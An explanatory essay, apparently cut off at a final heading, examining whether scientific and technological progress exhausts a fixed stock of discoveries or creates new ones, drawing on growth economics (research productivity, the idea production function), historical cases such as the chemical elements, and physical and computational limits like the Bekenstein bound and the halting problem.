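# Does Technological Progress Use Up a Fixed Stock of Discoveries or Create New Ones?

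## Two pictures of where discoveries come from

Scientists and economists disagree about how progress affects the supply of remaining discoveries. Some think the supply is fixed and researchers make the easy discoveries first, so progress must slow and may one day end. Others think discoveries bring new problems and new tools that replenish the supply. The answer matters for how countries fund research and for living standards, since growth economists attribute the long-run rise in incomes largely to new ideas.

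Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen described two views of scientific discovery in a 2018 essay that the blog Nintil quotes at length. On the pessimistic view, science is like exploring a continent. Early explorers find the major features easily, later ones travel farther to find less, and eventually the map is nearly full. On the optimistic view, new levels of complexity keep raising new questions. A physicist who knows the equations for a single water molecule would be unlikely to predict rainbows or breaking waves from them, and each such phenomenon can support its own field. The optimistic view got its slogan from the title of the engineer Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, although Nintil points out that Bush never argued in it that the frontier has no end.

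Nielsen, a physicist and co-author of the standard textbook on quantum computing, took up the subject again in April 2026 with Dwarkesh Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Michael Nielsen*. He thought that the tree of possible science and technology is far larger than most people suppose, and that humanity is still near the bottom of it. A common objection is that researchers have already picked the low-hanging fruit, the discoveries that were easiest to make with the knowledge and tools of the time, so further effort brings diminishing returns. Patel thought the record supported the objection, since the number of scientists in the world has grown exponentially.

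Nielsen replied with an analogy to a dessert table at a wedding. The hosts put out thirty desserts, and because the guests have similar tastes, the best ones go first and latecomers choose among what is left. Returns diminish in this way if the hosts set the table only once, but if someone keeps restocking it, a better dessert may well appear late in the evening. Nielsen's example of restocking was computer science, which grew out of abstruse questions in logic and the philosophy of mathematics and suddenly allowed newcomers in their early twenties to make major breakthroughs. The argument for diminishing returns also works only if the guests can see what is on offer, and Nielsen said that before computer science existed, "we just weren't able to see what was there."

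Patel later returned to the point, citing the best-known measurements of it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) examines how much research it takes to keep progress steady in one industry after another. For computer chips, Patel recalled that transistor density rises 40 percent a year and that the number of researchers has to rise 9 percent a year to keep it going; the paper's own figures are about 35 percent and a little under 7 percent. Nielsen objected that each of these cases follows one narrow metric, so a count of transistors leaves out the arrival of graphics processors, which opened up parallel computing. But Nielsen conceded that, even with new types of progress in view, "there does still seem to be some phenomenon of diminishing returns." Nielsen left open the cause, which might lie in the structure of the world or in things that have hardly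 changed, such as the individual minds that do the work and the institutions around them.

### What each picture claims

The possibility space is the set of everything that anyone could discover or build. According to the finite-pool picture, this space is limited, researchers make the easiest discoveries first, and the knowledge they gain does too little to make the remaining ones easier. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022), an article sceptical of the picture, describes it as an orchard where pickers strip the lowest branches and then have to jump, climb or fetch a ladder. Nintil compares bounded useful knowledge to a mine. Discovery speeds up at first, because early ideas lead to others, and then slows as the mine empties, so total knowledge follows an S-shaped curve.

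In the generative picture, each discovery brings more possible discoveries within researchers' reach, quickly enough to replace those already made. It doesn't add to the possibility space, which already contains everything anyone could discover. Nielsen likewise writes that public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, "lay hidden" in the theory of computation from the 1930s on.

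Both sides can accept that a single field eventually runs out of discoveries. Works in Progress uses the example of music, where progressive rock no longer produces as much novelty as it did in the 1970s, while hyperpop, a genre of the late 2010s, produced a great deal. Nintil likewise expects progress in any one field to follow an S-curve and eventually end, while new fields add new curves. The two sides disagree about the supply of new fields. A defender of the finite-pool picture can argue that fields also come from a finite pool, and that the most productive ones were found first.

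### Size, cost and worth

The argument between Nielsen and Patel mixes three separate questions: how large the space of possible discoveries is, how the effort needed for the next discovery changes as discoveries accumulate, and whether the next discovery is worth as much as the last.

Discoveries can get harder to make even if there are infinitely many of them. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, so mathematicians will never run out of primes to find, but larger numbers take more computation to test, and each new record is generally harder to reach than the last. A finite supply can also be too large for anyone to exhaust. The growth economist Charles Jones (2023), in *How I Work and Other Random Points*, notes that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than the universe has atoms, so a chemist trying them would never notice that the number is limited.

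A finite stock also doesn't mean that costs are rising at any particular moment. The Earth holds a limited amount of oil, and forecasters have worried about "peak oil" since the middle of the twentieth century, but Works in Progress observes that better drilling and surveying have so far kept ahead of depletion. Nintil adds that US figures still show the decline forecasters predicted if shale oil is excluded. Costs depend on whether depletion outpaces improvements in tools, and either can stay ahead for decades. Costs may also rise because researchers have become worse at making discoveries, rather than because the stock is running out. Works in Progress suspects that they have become worse, partly because scientists now spend so much of their time applying for grants.

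A discovery's value may not match its size or the resources it took to make. Nintil notes that mathematicians could go on proving theorems forever, but that alone wouldn't stop people from ageing. Better telescopes have let astronomers detect a growing number of planets around other stars, but the blog's author finds it hard to argue that these discoveries are useful. They became easier to make without becoming more valuable. To compare value directly, Collison and Nielsen asked scientists in 2018 to choose the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* describes how a physicist might have to choose between giant magnetoresistance, which won the prize in 2007, and the Compton effect, which won it in 1927. Such a survey measures how valuable scientists think a discovery is, but not the resources it took.

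Nielsen argues mainly that the tree of possible technologies is so large that nobody will ever explore most of it. Patel's evidence is about how hard discoveries are to make. Both can be right, which helps to explain why Nielsen could concede diminishing returns without giving up the larger claim. Nintil concludes that the two pictures differ mainly in mood, since one side thinks that what remains is practically endless and the other that it is large but starting to run short. That seems fair about size, because a vast finite space and an infinite one look the same to people exploring them. It is less fair about difficulty, where the pictures disagree about whether each discovery makes the next one harder or easier.

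### How economists measure the cost of progress

Economists study the cost question with total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery bakes a tenth more bread with the same ovens and the same hours of work, its TFP has risen by a tenth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures TFP in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) by dividing an index of output by an index of combined inputs. In 2025 the output of private businesses outside farming grew 2.6 percent and their inputs grew 1.7 percent, so TFP grew 0.8 percent (the figures are rounded), close to its average of 0.9 percent a year since 1987.

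TFP is the usual measure of technical progress, but a rough one, because anything that raises output without adding inputs counts towards it. Jones illustrates this with an economy that makes only steel and lattes. Each worker makes one unit of either, and total output is the square root of the product of the two quantities. With a tenth of the workers in steel, output per worker is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. Moving workers until half are in steel raises output per worker to 0.5, so TFP rises by two thirds without any new discovery.

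Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, so the yearly increase keeps getting bigger. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) reports that income per person in the United States has grown close to exponentially since 1870, at just under 2 percent a year. At that rate, incomes double about every 35 years.

Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by the number of effective researchers. Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of people the money could hire. If 200 researchers now produce the 2 percent growth that 100 once produced, research productivity has halved. Because growth is measured as a percentage, keeping it constant requires larger improvements as technology advances. Bloom and colleagues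 acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A fall in research productivity also doesn't show whether each discovery takes more researchers or takes the same number and adds less to technology.

A single equation holds these quantities together:

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by TFP, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. S is the number of effective researchers. The constant θ (theta) sets the scale so that the units on the two sides match. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress increases when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress. If it is 0.75, they produce only about 1.7 times as much because some of them duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping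 on toes.

The exponent φ (phi) bears most directly on the two pictures, because it describes how past discoveries affect research today. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022), a positive φ means that past discoveries make researchers more productive at finding new ideas, and a negative φ means that past discoveries make new ideas harder to find. Economists call the negative case fishing out, after a lake where each catch leaves fewer fish. φ is the net effect of the help researchers get from inherited theories and instruments and the difficulty they face because the easy discoveries have already been made.

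The size of φ matters as well as its sign. Suppose that technology doubles while the number of researchers stays the same:

| φ | Yearly addition to technology | Yearly growth rate of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doubles | stays the same |
| 0.5 | rises by 41 percent | falls by 29 percent |
| 0 | stays the same | halves |
| −1 | halves | falls by 75 percent |

With φ at 0.5, past discoveries help. The same number of researchers adds more to technology each year than it used to, but the growth rate and research productivity both fall because the additions don't keep pace with the total. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't prove fishing out. Dividing the equation by A and by S gives research productivity as θ · S^(λ−1) · A^(φ−1), which declines as technology advances whenever φ is below 1, and declines as researchers multiply whenever λ is below 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024),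 in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation in terms of the growth rate, with an exponent β (beta) equal to 1 − φ. When economists report that β is positive, and that ideas are in this sense getting harder to find, they mean that φ is below 1. Fishing out requires β to be above 1.

However negative φ is, A^φ never reaches zero, so in this equation researchers always find something. A person can therefore accept fishing out and still believe that the possibility space is infinite. Fernald and Jones drop this restriction by replacing A^φ with a curve of any shape. They sketch several futures that share the same past. New ideas could go on getting harder to find, much as before. The curve could instead turn upward, making research easier, or move in waves as broadly useful technologies arrive. It could also fall to zero. This is the only one of these futures in which ideas run out,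 and a good fit to historical data cannot rule it out.

Fitting the equation to history also requires deciding whose research counts. Erdil and colleagues recount that Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light but gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs drew on more kinds of research than they could add up. The generative picture would lead us to expect this kind of borrowing between fields, which is also where the input data are weakest. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input fits the record of progress significantly better than setting λ to zero, which amounts to assuming that the number of researchers makes no difference. This is probably because the available records are too short and too noisy to show what difference it makes.

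## The argument that the easiest discoveries go first

The term "fishing out" names an effect without explaining why past discoveries should make later ones harder to find. The usual explanation, that people make the easiest discoveries first, has five premises when written out in full:

1. There is a fixed stock of discoveries.
2. Searchers can see roughly what the stock contains.
3. They agree about which discoveries are easy or valuable.
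4. They make those discoveries first.
5. Nothing refills the stock.

If all five are true, each discovery will be harder to make than the last, or worth less. The argument's defenders rarely state it this fully, and they apply it to different things.

### Who has made the argument

The physicist Richard Feynman applied this argument to the fundamental laws of nature in his 1964 lecture *Seeking New Laws*. He compared finding them to discovering America: "You only discover it once." He doubted that physicists could go on finding new laws for another thousand years. Either they would learn all of them, or they would explain 99.9 percent of phenomena and find each remaining exception harder to measure and less interesting. He expected other research to continue, such as work on how one level of phenomena connects to another, as in biology.

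The molecular biologist Gunther Stent extended the argument to the arts and all the sciences in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). According to Dickerson and Delbrück, two Caltech professors who reviewed the book, Stent thought that chemistry and biology had few deep problems left. He thought physics had no such limit, but its experiments were becoming too expensive. Mathematics was also unlimited, because Kurt Gödel had proved that no workable set of axioms settles every question about numbers, but its problems might become too hard for the human brain. Stent also thought that progress weakens the drive behind it, because people who grow up in security feel less need to master nature. Dickerson complained that Stent was inconsistent in calling chemistry a dead end because its subject is finite and physics a dead end because its subject is infinite. But the two claims are compatible,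 because an inexhaustible subject can still become too expensive to pursue.

The science journalist John Horgan brought the argument to a wide public in 1996 with his book *The End of Science*. In *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?*, published the same year, he called past success by far the greatest threat to the future of science. He meant pure science, the attempt to understand the universe and our place in it, where he expected further research to fill in details. A decade later, in *The Final Frontier*, he compared science with exploration, in which people still come across a new lemur or a strange deep-sea bacterium but nobody expects to find dinosaurs living in a hidden cavern.

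Horgan has since wavered on his thesis. In *My Doubts about The End of Science*, Horgan (2023) questioned the premise that scientists already have an accurate map of reality, because experts cannot agree on what quantum mechanics implies about matter, space and time. If the map is wrong, large discoveries may remain. By February 2026, in *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, Horgan (2026) had returned to the thesis, decided that the book had not been gloomy enough, and extended the claim to applied science.

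Tyler Cowen applied the argument to living standards in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), where he wrote that "the trees are more bare than we would like to think." Yamamura quotes this passage in *Systemic Slowdown* in order to dispute it. Cowen's low-hanging fruit included free land and immigrant labour as well as powerful new technologies, so it covers much more than discoveries. A Cato Institute review objects that Cowen relies on median family income, whose growth slowed after 1973, while output per person kept growing fairly well. A shortage of new technology should have slowed both.

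Robert Gordon's version of the argument concerns inventions that change daily life. Gordon's *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) credits the inventions of 1870 to 1900, among them electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, with some eighty years of fast growth, and says many of them "could happen only once". First Things' *Slow Grow* quotes an example from Gordon's later book: when people could make light by flicking a switch instead of striking a match, the process had changed for good. Later lamps may be cheaper and better, but they cannot repeat the change from matches to switches. This argument is about how much discoveries are worth, and it could be true even if new ones were no harder to make.

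Gordon also argues that he doesn't need to predict a slowdown, because it has already happened. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, Gordon (2014) calculates that American output per hour grew 2.36 percent a year in the eight decades before 1972 and 1.59 percent a year afterwards. He forecasts even slower growth in incomes, but mainly because of ageing, stalled education, inequality and public debt, so even if the forecast came true, it would not be evidence for or against the finite-pool picture.

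### The chemical elements

The discovery of the chemical elements is the clearest case for the argument. People have known gold, copper and iron since antiquity. Bhaskar (2021) recounts in *Is science stuck?* that chemists usually found the more plentiful elements first, with fairly simple experiments, and that one person could make a large difference. Humphry Davy, for example, isolated potassium, sodium and calcium by himself. The periodic table held 63 elements when Dmitri Mendeleev presented it in 1869. It now holds 118, and the recent additions decay in moments. One Russian laboratory built a $60 million experiment to look for the next two.

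In *Is Science Slowing Down?*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares two discoveries more than three centuries apart. Around 1670, an experimenter found phosphorus in urine. To make element 117, an international team obtained a rare isotope from Tennessee, shipped it to Russia, mounted it on a titanium film, took it to an accelerator in a second Russian city and bombarded it with a custom-made form of calcium. Theorists in several countries then analyzed the data and found signs that the element had existed for a few milliseconds.

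Bhaskar notes that the rate of discovery of elements fell in the middle of the nineteenth century and rose again towards its end, when new techniques allowed chemists to find the noble gases and then the radioactive elements. Argon, a noble gas, makes up nearly 1 percent of the air, but chemists overlooked it until the 1890s because it reacts with almost nothing.

Elements also fit the argument's premises unusually well. Each has an atomic number, and after 1869 chemists could look for elements to fill the gaps in the periodic table, while few other fields have a list of what is missing. Bhaskar adds that the number of elements discovered per chemistry paper has declined up to the present. But most chemists stopped looking for elements long ago and now study what can be made from them.

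In *Quantifying the ease of scientific discovery*, the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman looked for the same pattern in elements, mammal species and minor planets such as asteroids. He used size as a measure of difficulty, since small animals and small asteroids are hard to spot and heavy elements are hard to make. As The Independent reported, the ease of discovery fell by the same fraction each year, so it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis concede in *Eurekometrics* that size is a crude proxy. Size also doesn't account for better tools. Astronomers find smaller asteroids partly because their telescopes have improved, so the trend doesn't show that finding an asteroid takes more effort than it used to.

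### Why costs rise even without an order

New discoveries can take more effort over time even if none is easier than any other. Suppose there are 1,000 possible discoveries, and each try is equally likely to turn up any of them, including those already found. The chance that a particular discovery is still unmade after n tries is (999/1000)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−n/1000). It falls to one half after about 693 tries (1,000 × ln 2) and to 1 percent after about 4,605 (1,000 × ln 100).

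| Share of items found | Tries so far | Average tries for the next new item |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 693 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 2,303 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 4,605 | 100 |

The last item takes 1,000 tries on average. Each new discovery takes more tries than the one before because searchers keep finding what they already have. This happens even if they can't see the stock or don't agree about it, but only if they repeat tries. If they never made the same try twice, they would find something new every time until the stock suddenly ran out.

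Real researchers are somewhere in between, because they publish their successes but often not their failures. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* describes a proposal by the investment analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues that drug companies appoint a "Dead Drug Officer", who would examine each failed drug and report the findings to a journal and to funding agencies. Such reports would save other researchers from repeating failed attempts.

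If some items are easier to find than others, random search also tends to find the easy ones first. Suppose half of the 1,000 items are each nine times as likely to turn up as the others. After 693 tries, searchers will have found about 71 percent of the easy items and only 13 percent of the hard ones.

Researchers searching blindly would still tend to make the easiest discoveries first, just as blindfolded wedding guests would tend to bump into the largest cake first. This weakens Nielsen's objection that diminishing returns require the guests to see the dessert table. However, the guests would find the best cake first only if it was also the largest, so blind search explains why discoveries get harder but not why they should become less valuable.

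People normally stop searching before the stock is empty. The essay *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* describes innovation as trying things and keeping what works, and argues that in most fields people eventually find something good enough and have little reason to continue. Its examples include cups, chairs and the Haber-Bosch process for making fertiliser. In the example with equally findable items, if each discovery is worth the effort of 20 tries, searchers should stop after finding 950 and leave the other 50 undiscovered.

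### Can searchers see the easy discoveries?

Gordon thinks people can foresee many future inventions. He answered critics who said that nobody can predict inventions by citing five forecasts, made between 1863 and 1949, that described many of the most important innovations of the next 50 to 100 years. The forecasts show that people can predict some inventions long in advance. But Gordon chose them because they came true, and they don't show how many later inventions nobody foresaw.

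Even the people who make a discovery may not know what it is worth. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2018), in *Building Taller Ladders*, says the laser's inventors reportedly thought of it as a technique "in search of an application." Physicists have since used lasers to cool samples to extremely low temperatures and to detect gravitational waves. People's ideas of what is valuable also change. Dickerson, reviewing Stent, imagined that at the dawn of farming, a scholar of hunting laments its decline and sees little use in writing. A farm adviser then who measured progress by newly domesticated species would have declared progress over after the first rapid successes.

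Dickerson meant the comparison as a warning against Stent's pessimism, but part of it supports Stent. By Dickerson's own account, most people as late as 1700 still lived much as early farmers had, with technology that had changed little in ten thousand years. New kinds of progress did come, but only after a very long wait.

Another problem with the premise that people make the easy discoveries first is that some easy-looking ones came very late. The physicist Jakob Schwichtenberg points out in *There is still plenty of low-hanging fruit in science* that thousands of years passed between the invention of the wheel and that of the bicycle or wheeled luggage. Mathematicians took about as long to seriously explore geometry without Euclid's fifth postulate, the rule about parallel lines. If people missed these for so long, they are probably missing others now.

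A defender of the argument can answer that such discoveries were not really available earlier. A wheeled suitcase is of little use without smooth floors and long walks through airports, and a practical bicycle needs light, precise metalwork. This answer works poorly for discoveries in geometry, which needed no new equipment.

Schwichtenberg also warns about hindsight. In a 1983 experiment, Daphna Baratz gave some students a true finding from social science and others its opposite, and most said they would have predicted the one they saw. Schwichtenberg concludes that old discoveries were harder than they now look, which makes the contrast between phosphorus and element 117 smaller. But the same bias affects Schwichtenberg's own examples, since wheeled luggage may seem obvious mainly because everyone has seen it.

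### Taller ladders

Mokyr accepts that researchers have already made many of the easy discoveries, but argues that science gives them better tools for making harder ones. Human eyes cannot see very small or distant things, and human brains calculate slowly, so better instruments let researchers discover facts they would otherwise miss. The telescope and the microscope made much of the seventeenth-century scientific revolution possible. X-ray crystallography, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal, contributed to the discovery of the structure of DNA and to 29 other projects that won Nobel Prizes.

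In the random-search example, suppose that a new instrument makes each try ten times cheaper once searchers have found 900 of the 1,000 equally findable items. The cost of a discovery then falls back to its starting level, but after only 90 more discoveries it is again ten times that level. To hold costs down, researchers need repeated tenfold improvements, each of which yields fewer discoveries than the last.

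Some tools have improved far more than tenfold. Mokyr reports that the cost of sequencing a genome fell from $95 million in 2001 to about $1,250 in 2015, a factor of 76,000. An improvement of that size would make even the last of the 1,000 items cheaper to find than the first was. But sequencing is a measurement, and biologists still have to find out what the genes do.

Bhaskar replies with the example of archaeology. Archaeologists now have satellite images, drones and lidar, which maps the ground with laser light, and are better able than ever to make significant finds. But Bhaskar thinks none of their recent finds compares with Troy, Machu Picchu or Tutankhamun's tomb. He and Mokyr both mention lidar surveys of the ancient Maya. Mokyr uses the surveys to show how powerful new tools are, since they radically raised estimates of the civilisation's size. Bhaskar lists sixty thousand hidden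 Maya structures among modern finds that are impressive but fall short of the early ones. Both can be right, because Mokyr is writing about what archaeologists can find and Bhaskar about how much it matters. Bhaskar admits that archaeology is a special case because it has a finite number of sites to dig.

Schwichtenberg argues that better tools are evidence against the finite-pool picture. Researchers can now open almost any paper in seconds and run large simulations on a laptop. If difficulty had been holding them back, these tools should have produced a surge of discoveries, but Schwichtenberg sees none. Peer review, bureaucracy and a funding system that favours older researchers may therefore be to blame instead.

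Alexander thinks institutions cannot be the main cause, because the pattern is too old and too widespread. By a rough estimate, ancient Greece had a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, and Alexander doubts that modern scientists make a thousand times as many great discoveries. Marathon records have not fallen faster since the sport spread around the world. If economic growth had kept pace with the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50 percent a year. Alexander concludes that people should expect exponentially growing effort to produce steady progress, and that only a shortage of easy discoveries explains this.

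This is a good argument against blaming recent changes in universities, but it doesn't show that the easy discoveries went first. When φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries make new ones easier, yet steady growth still requires a rising number of researchers. Runners are also limited by the human body, which has little to do with a stock of ideas.

### Why failed forecasts don't settle it

The most common objection is that people have announced the end of science before and been wrong. In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles, and he quoted an eminent colleague's view that future truths would lie "in the sixth place of decimals." Within about thirty years physicists had discovered radioactivity, relativity and quantum mechanics. Similarly, Stent thought by 1969 that molecular genetics had become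 respectable and dull, but within five years biologists had learned to splice genes from one organism into another.

Horgan answers that the usual story is exaggerated. Physicists of the 1890s were still arguing about whether atoms exist, and the historian Stephen Brush has called the supposed calm of Victorian physics a myth. The tale of a patent official who resigned because there was nothing left to invent is false. Horgan also denies that past progress implies future progress, since a few centuries of rapid discovery may be an exception in human history. Fast progress doesn't show that much is left to discover, because if knowledge breeds knowledge and the supply is limited, science may move fastest just before the supply runs out.

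A simpler reason the failures don't refute the argument is that a finite stock runs out only once, so anyone who announces the end before then will be wrong. In the random-search example, a pessimist who declared the search over after every hundredth discovery would be wrong nine times and right the tenth. We should therefore expect a record of failed forecasts whether the stock of discoveries is fixed or growing.

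The failures do show how badly people judge what is left. Searchers in the example could make a fair estimate, because the share of tries that are repeats equals the share of the stock already found. If nine tries in ten are repeats, about 90 percent has been found. But the estimate covers only what their present methods can detect. Chemists who analysed air in 1890 kept finding the same gases and missed the argon in every sample.

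## Whether the set of possible technologies is finite or fixed in advance

The argument that easy discoveries are made first assumes a fixed stock of discoveries. Physics gives that assumption some support for physical devices. Mathematics seems to contradict it, because nobody can run out of theorems. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman rejects the idea of a stock altogether, arguing that nobody could say beforehand what it contains.

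### A limit on the number of designs

Physicists think that any region of limited size and energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states, so although a metal rod can mathematically have infinitely many lengths, no measurement could tell all of them apart. Jacob Bekenstein reached this conclusion by reasoning about black holes. Entropy is, roughly, the amount of information needed to specify a system's exact state, and under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall. The lecture notes *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) explain that if matter could hold unlimited entropy, someone could turn it into a black hole with less entropy than the matter had, violating the second law.

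*Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) gives the limit, called the Bekenstein bound, as

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

Here S is the entropy, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, and E is the system's total energy, including the energy of its mass. The constants k, ħ and c are Boltzmann's constant, the reduced Planck constant and the speed of light. Dividing by k ln 2 converts the entropy into bits. For a one-kilogram object that fits inside a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Each bit doubles the number of possible states, so there are at most 2^(2.6 × 10⁴²) distinguishable versions of such an object, a number with about 8 × 10⁴¹ digits. Ordinary materials have far less entropy than this limit allows. A kilogram of water at room temperature has about 4 × 10²⁶ bits.

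The formula was hard to make precise, because quantum theory assigns infinite entropy to any region, even an empty one. Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, solved this by subtracting the entropy of empty space, and proved a version of the bound. The bound may not limit every kind of information, however. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, studied messages from a sender with access to all of space to an accelerating receiver who can see only part of it. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound, but zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource, obeyed it only when Hayden and Wang restricted the sender too. This exception probably matters little for technology, since a person who builds and inspects a device in one laboratory is restricted as both sender and receiver.

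A civilisation could not escape such a limit by spreading through space forever, because the universe's accelerating expansion creates a horizon beyond which nothing can ever reach us. *Biocosmology* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible configurations of the whole observable universe at about e^(10¹²⁴), which is also finite.

### Why the limit may never matter

These numbers are far larger than the number of designs that anyone could try. A physical system's energy limits how many elementary operations, such as flipping a bit, it can perform each second. Lloyd uses this limit in *Computational capacity of the universe* to calculate that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. An engineer with 400 yes-or-no choices, about as much information as fifty characters of text, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, or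 about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Even if each operation had tested one design, the universe could not have tested them all.

Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, makes a similar comparison with proteins. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 200 can have 20²⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁶⁰. Kauffman imagines that each of the universe's 10⁸⁰ particles makes one protein in every Planck time, the shortest interval that physicists consider meaningful. He says that making each of these proteins once would take 10³⁹ times the age of the universe. His assumptions give a figure closer to 10¹¹⁹, but on either figure almost none of the possible proteins will ever exist.

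However, a vast number of untried designs doesn't guarantee a long run of improvements. If each of the engineer's 400 choices affects performance independently of the others, the engineer can test one design, change each choice in turn, keep the changes that help, and find the best of all 2⁴⁰⁰ designs after 401 tests. The size of the space matters only when choices interact, so that a change that helps in one design does harm in another. Real technologies lie between these cases. Engineers will probably never run out of designs to try, but they could run out of worthwhile improvements with nearly every design untried.

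### What endless theorems imply for technology

The supply of theorems is endless, because for every whole number n there is a theorem that n + 1 is larger than n, although these theorems are hardly worth stating. This doesn't depend on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found a mechanical procedure that answers every question about whole numbers that can be stated using addition but not multiplication, and that theory also has infinitely many theorems.

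Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that covers addition and multiplication will leave some statement about whole numbers neither proved nor refuted. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, but the larger set will leave another statement open, and so on forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever, a task known as the halting problem.

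No tool can turn every program into the shortest program that does the same thing. Such a tool would reduce every program that runs forever without input or output to the same tiny loop. Anyone could then solve the halting problem for programs without input or output by checking whether the tool produced that loop, which is impossible. However good programmers' tools become, they will therefore always miss some programs that someone could shorten.

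But it doesn't follow that useful inventions are endless. The missed improvement may save a few characters in a program nobody runs. Turing's result also applies to machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, points out that a finite machine following fixed rules must eventually repeat itself. If 400 bits are enough to record a machine's entire state, then a program still running after 2⁴⁰⁰ steps has returned to an earlier state and will never stop. So on a finite machine, waiting long enough always settles whether a program will stop. In practice the wait may be too long, since 2⁴⁰⁰ steps is more than Lloyd's limit for the whole universe. Programmers may find shortcuts for particular programs, but nothing guarantees that they will.

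The Bekenstein bound also means that mathematicians within a bounded region can write down and store only finitely many theorems, even though infinitely many are true. The endless supply of mathematical questions therefore doesn't give people an endless supply of different machines, or let them keep all the answers.

### Uses that nobody can list

Kauffman thinks it is a mistake to picture a set of possibilities at all. He developed this argument about biological evolution, but extends it to economies, legal systems and culture.

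Kauffman's argument starts from a contrast with physics. To predict how seven billiard balls will move, a physicist first specifies every combination of positions and momenta that the table allows, called the phase space, and then calculates which of them the balls will pass through. Kauffman says nobody can specify a phase space for living things, because the features that matter include functions, and new functions keep appearing.

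A part's function is only one of its effects. A heart pumps blood and makes sounds, but its function is to pump blood because that keeps the animal alive. If another effect becomes useful, the part gains a new function. Kauffman and Roli (2024), in *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition*, give the example of dinosaur scales that evolved to regulate temperature and later became flight feathers. They argue that nobody can deduce the new function from the old one. Someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight cannot infer from this that it will also crack open a coconut, because other paperweights won't.

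Kauffman also asks whether anyone could name all the uses of a screwdriver. Its owner can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, tie it to a stick to spear fish, or rent out the spear for 5 percent of the catch. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) calls such uses "indefinite in number and unorderable". Unlike whole numbers, uses have no order that a person can follow without missing any, so Kauffman concludes that no algorithm can list them. New uses also make further ones possible. Once a fish has a swim bladder, bacteria can evolve to live in it. Kauffman and Roli infer that nobody can treat the uses as a set, because nobody can list them, and that no mathematics based on sets can therefore predict the course of evolution.

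Lacking a natural order does not make a set impossible to list. Sentences have no natural order either, but a computer can print every possible string of letters, starting with the shortest and going alphabetically within each length. Any use that a person can describe in words will eventually appear. The hard part is telling which strings describe something that works. In mathematics, a set doesn't have to be listable anyway. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain all the real numbers, and physicists use the real numbers constantly.

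Whether an object has a certain use can also be a definite fact that nobody knows. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) defines an affordance, an action that an object makes possible, as a relation between actors, objects and environments. A particular person either can or cannot spear fish with a particular screwdriver in a particular river. Kauffman could reply that evolution and invention keep producing new actors and environments, but these are also arrangements of matter, and the Bekenstein bound allows only finitely many of them in a bounded region.

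Cortês and colleagues, who include Kauffman, nearly concede the point. They accept that a complete space of states for the molecules in an amoeba must "exist" in some Platonic sense. They object that nobody knows how to construct it or calculate with it, and that almost none of its states are alive. That is a serious obstacle for a biologist, but it concerns what people can know about the possibilities.

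Palessandro works out how much of Kauffman's claim survives if the underlying physical states are fixed. Any practical description of a system groups together states that it treats as the same. A temperature reading, for example, groups together all the arrangements of molecules that have that temperature. Ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, which could all be listed. If there are infinitely many states, no list can include every possible grouping, but most of the groupings would be meaningless to people.

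Palessandro then describes a system in which a complete list exists and prediction still fails. In simplified form, the system has an endless row of switches, each on or off, and a display. A computer runs every possible program, a few steps at a time, and whenever program number n stops, the display shows the position of switch number n. To predict the display, an observer needs to know a switch's position only if its program eventually stops. Working out beforehand which switches matter would therefore require solving the halting problem. The display will eventually show every switch that matters, but no method can identify all the switches it will never show.

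The example is artificial and depends on an unlimited number of switches, but it shows that a person could know every possible variable and every rule and still be unable to say which variables will matter. That is weaker than Kauffman's claim that there is no set to write down. Applied to technology, the switch example undermines the premise that searchers can see roughly what the stock contains, but not the premise that the stock is fixed. Searchers can deplete a stock they cannot see, as in the example of random search among 1,000 discoveries.

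### What the basic laws leave undiscovered

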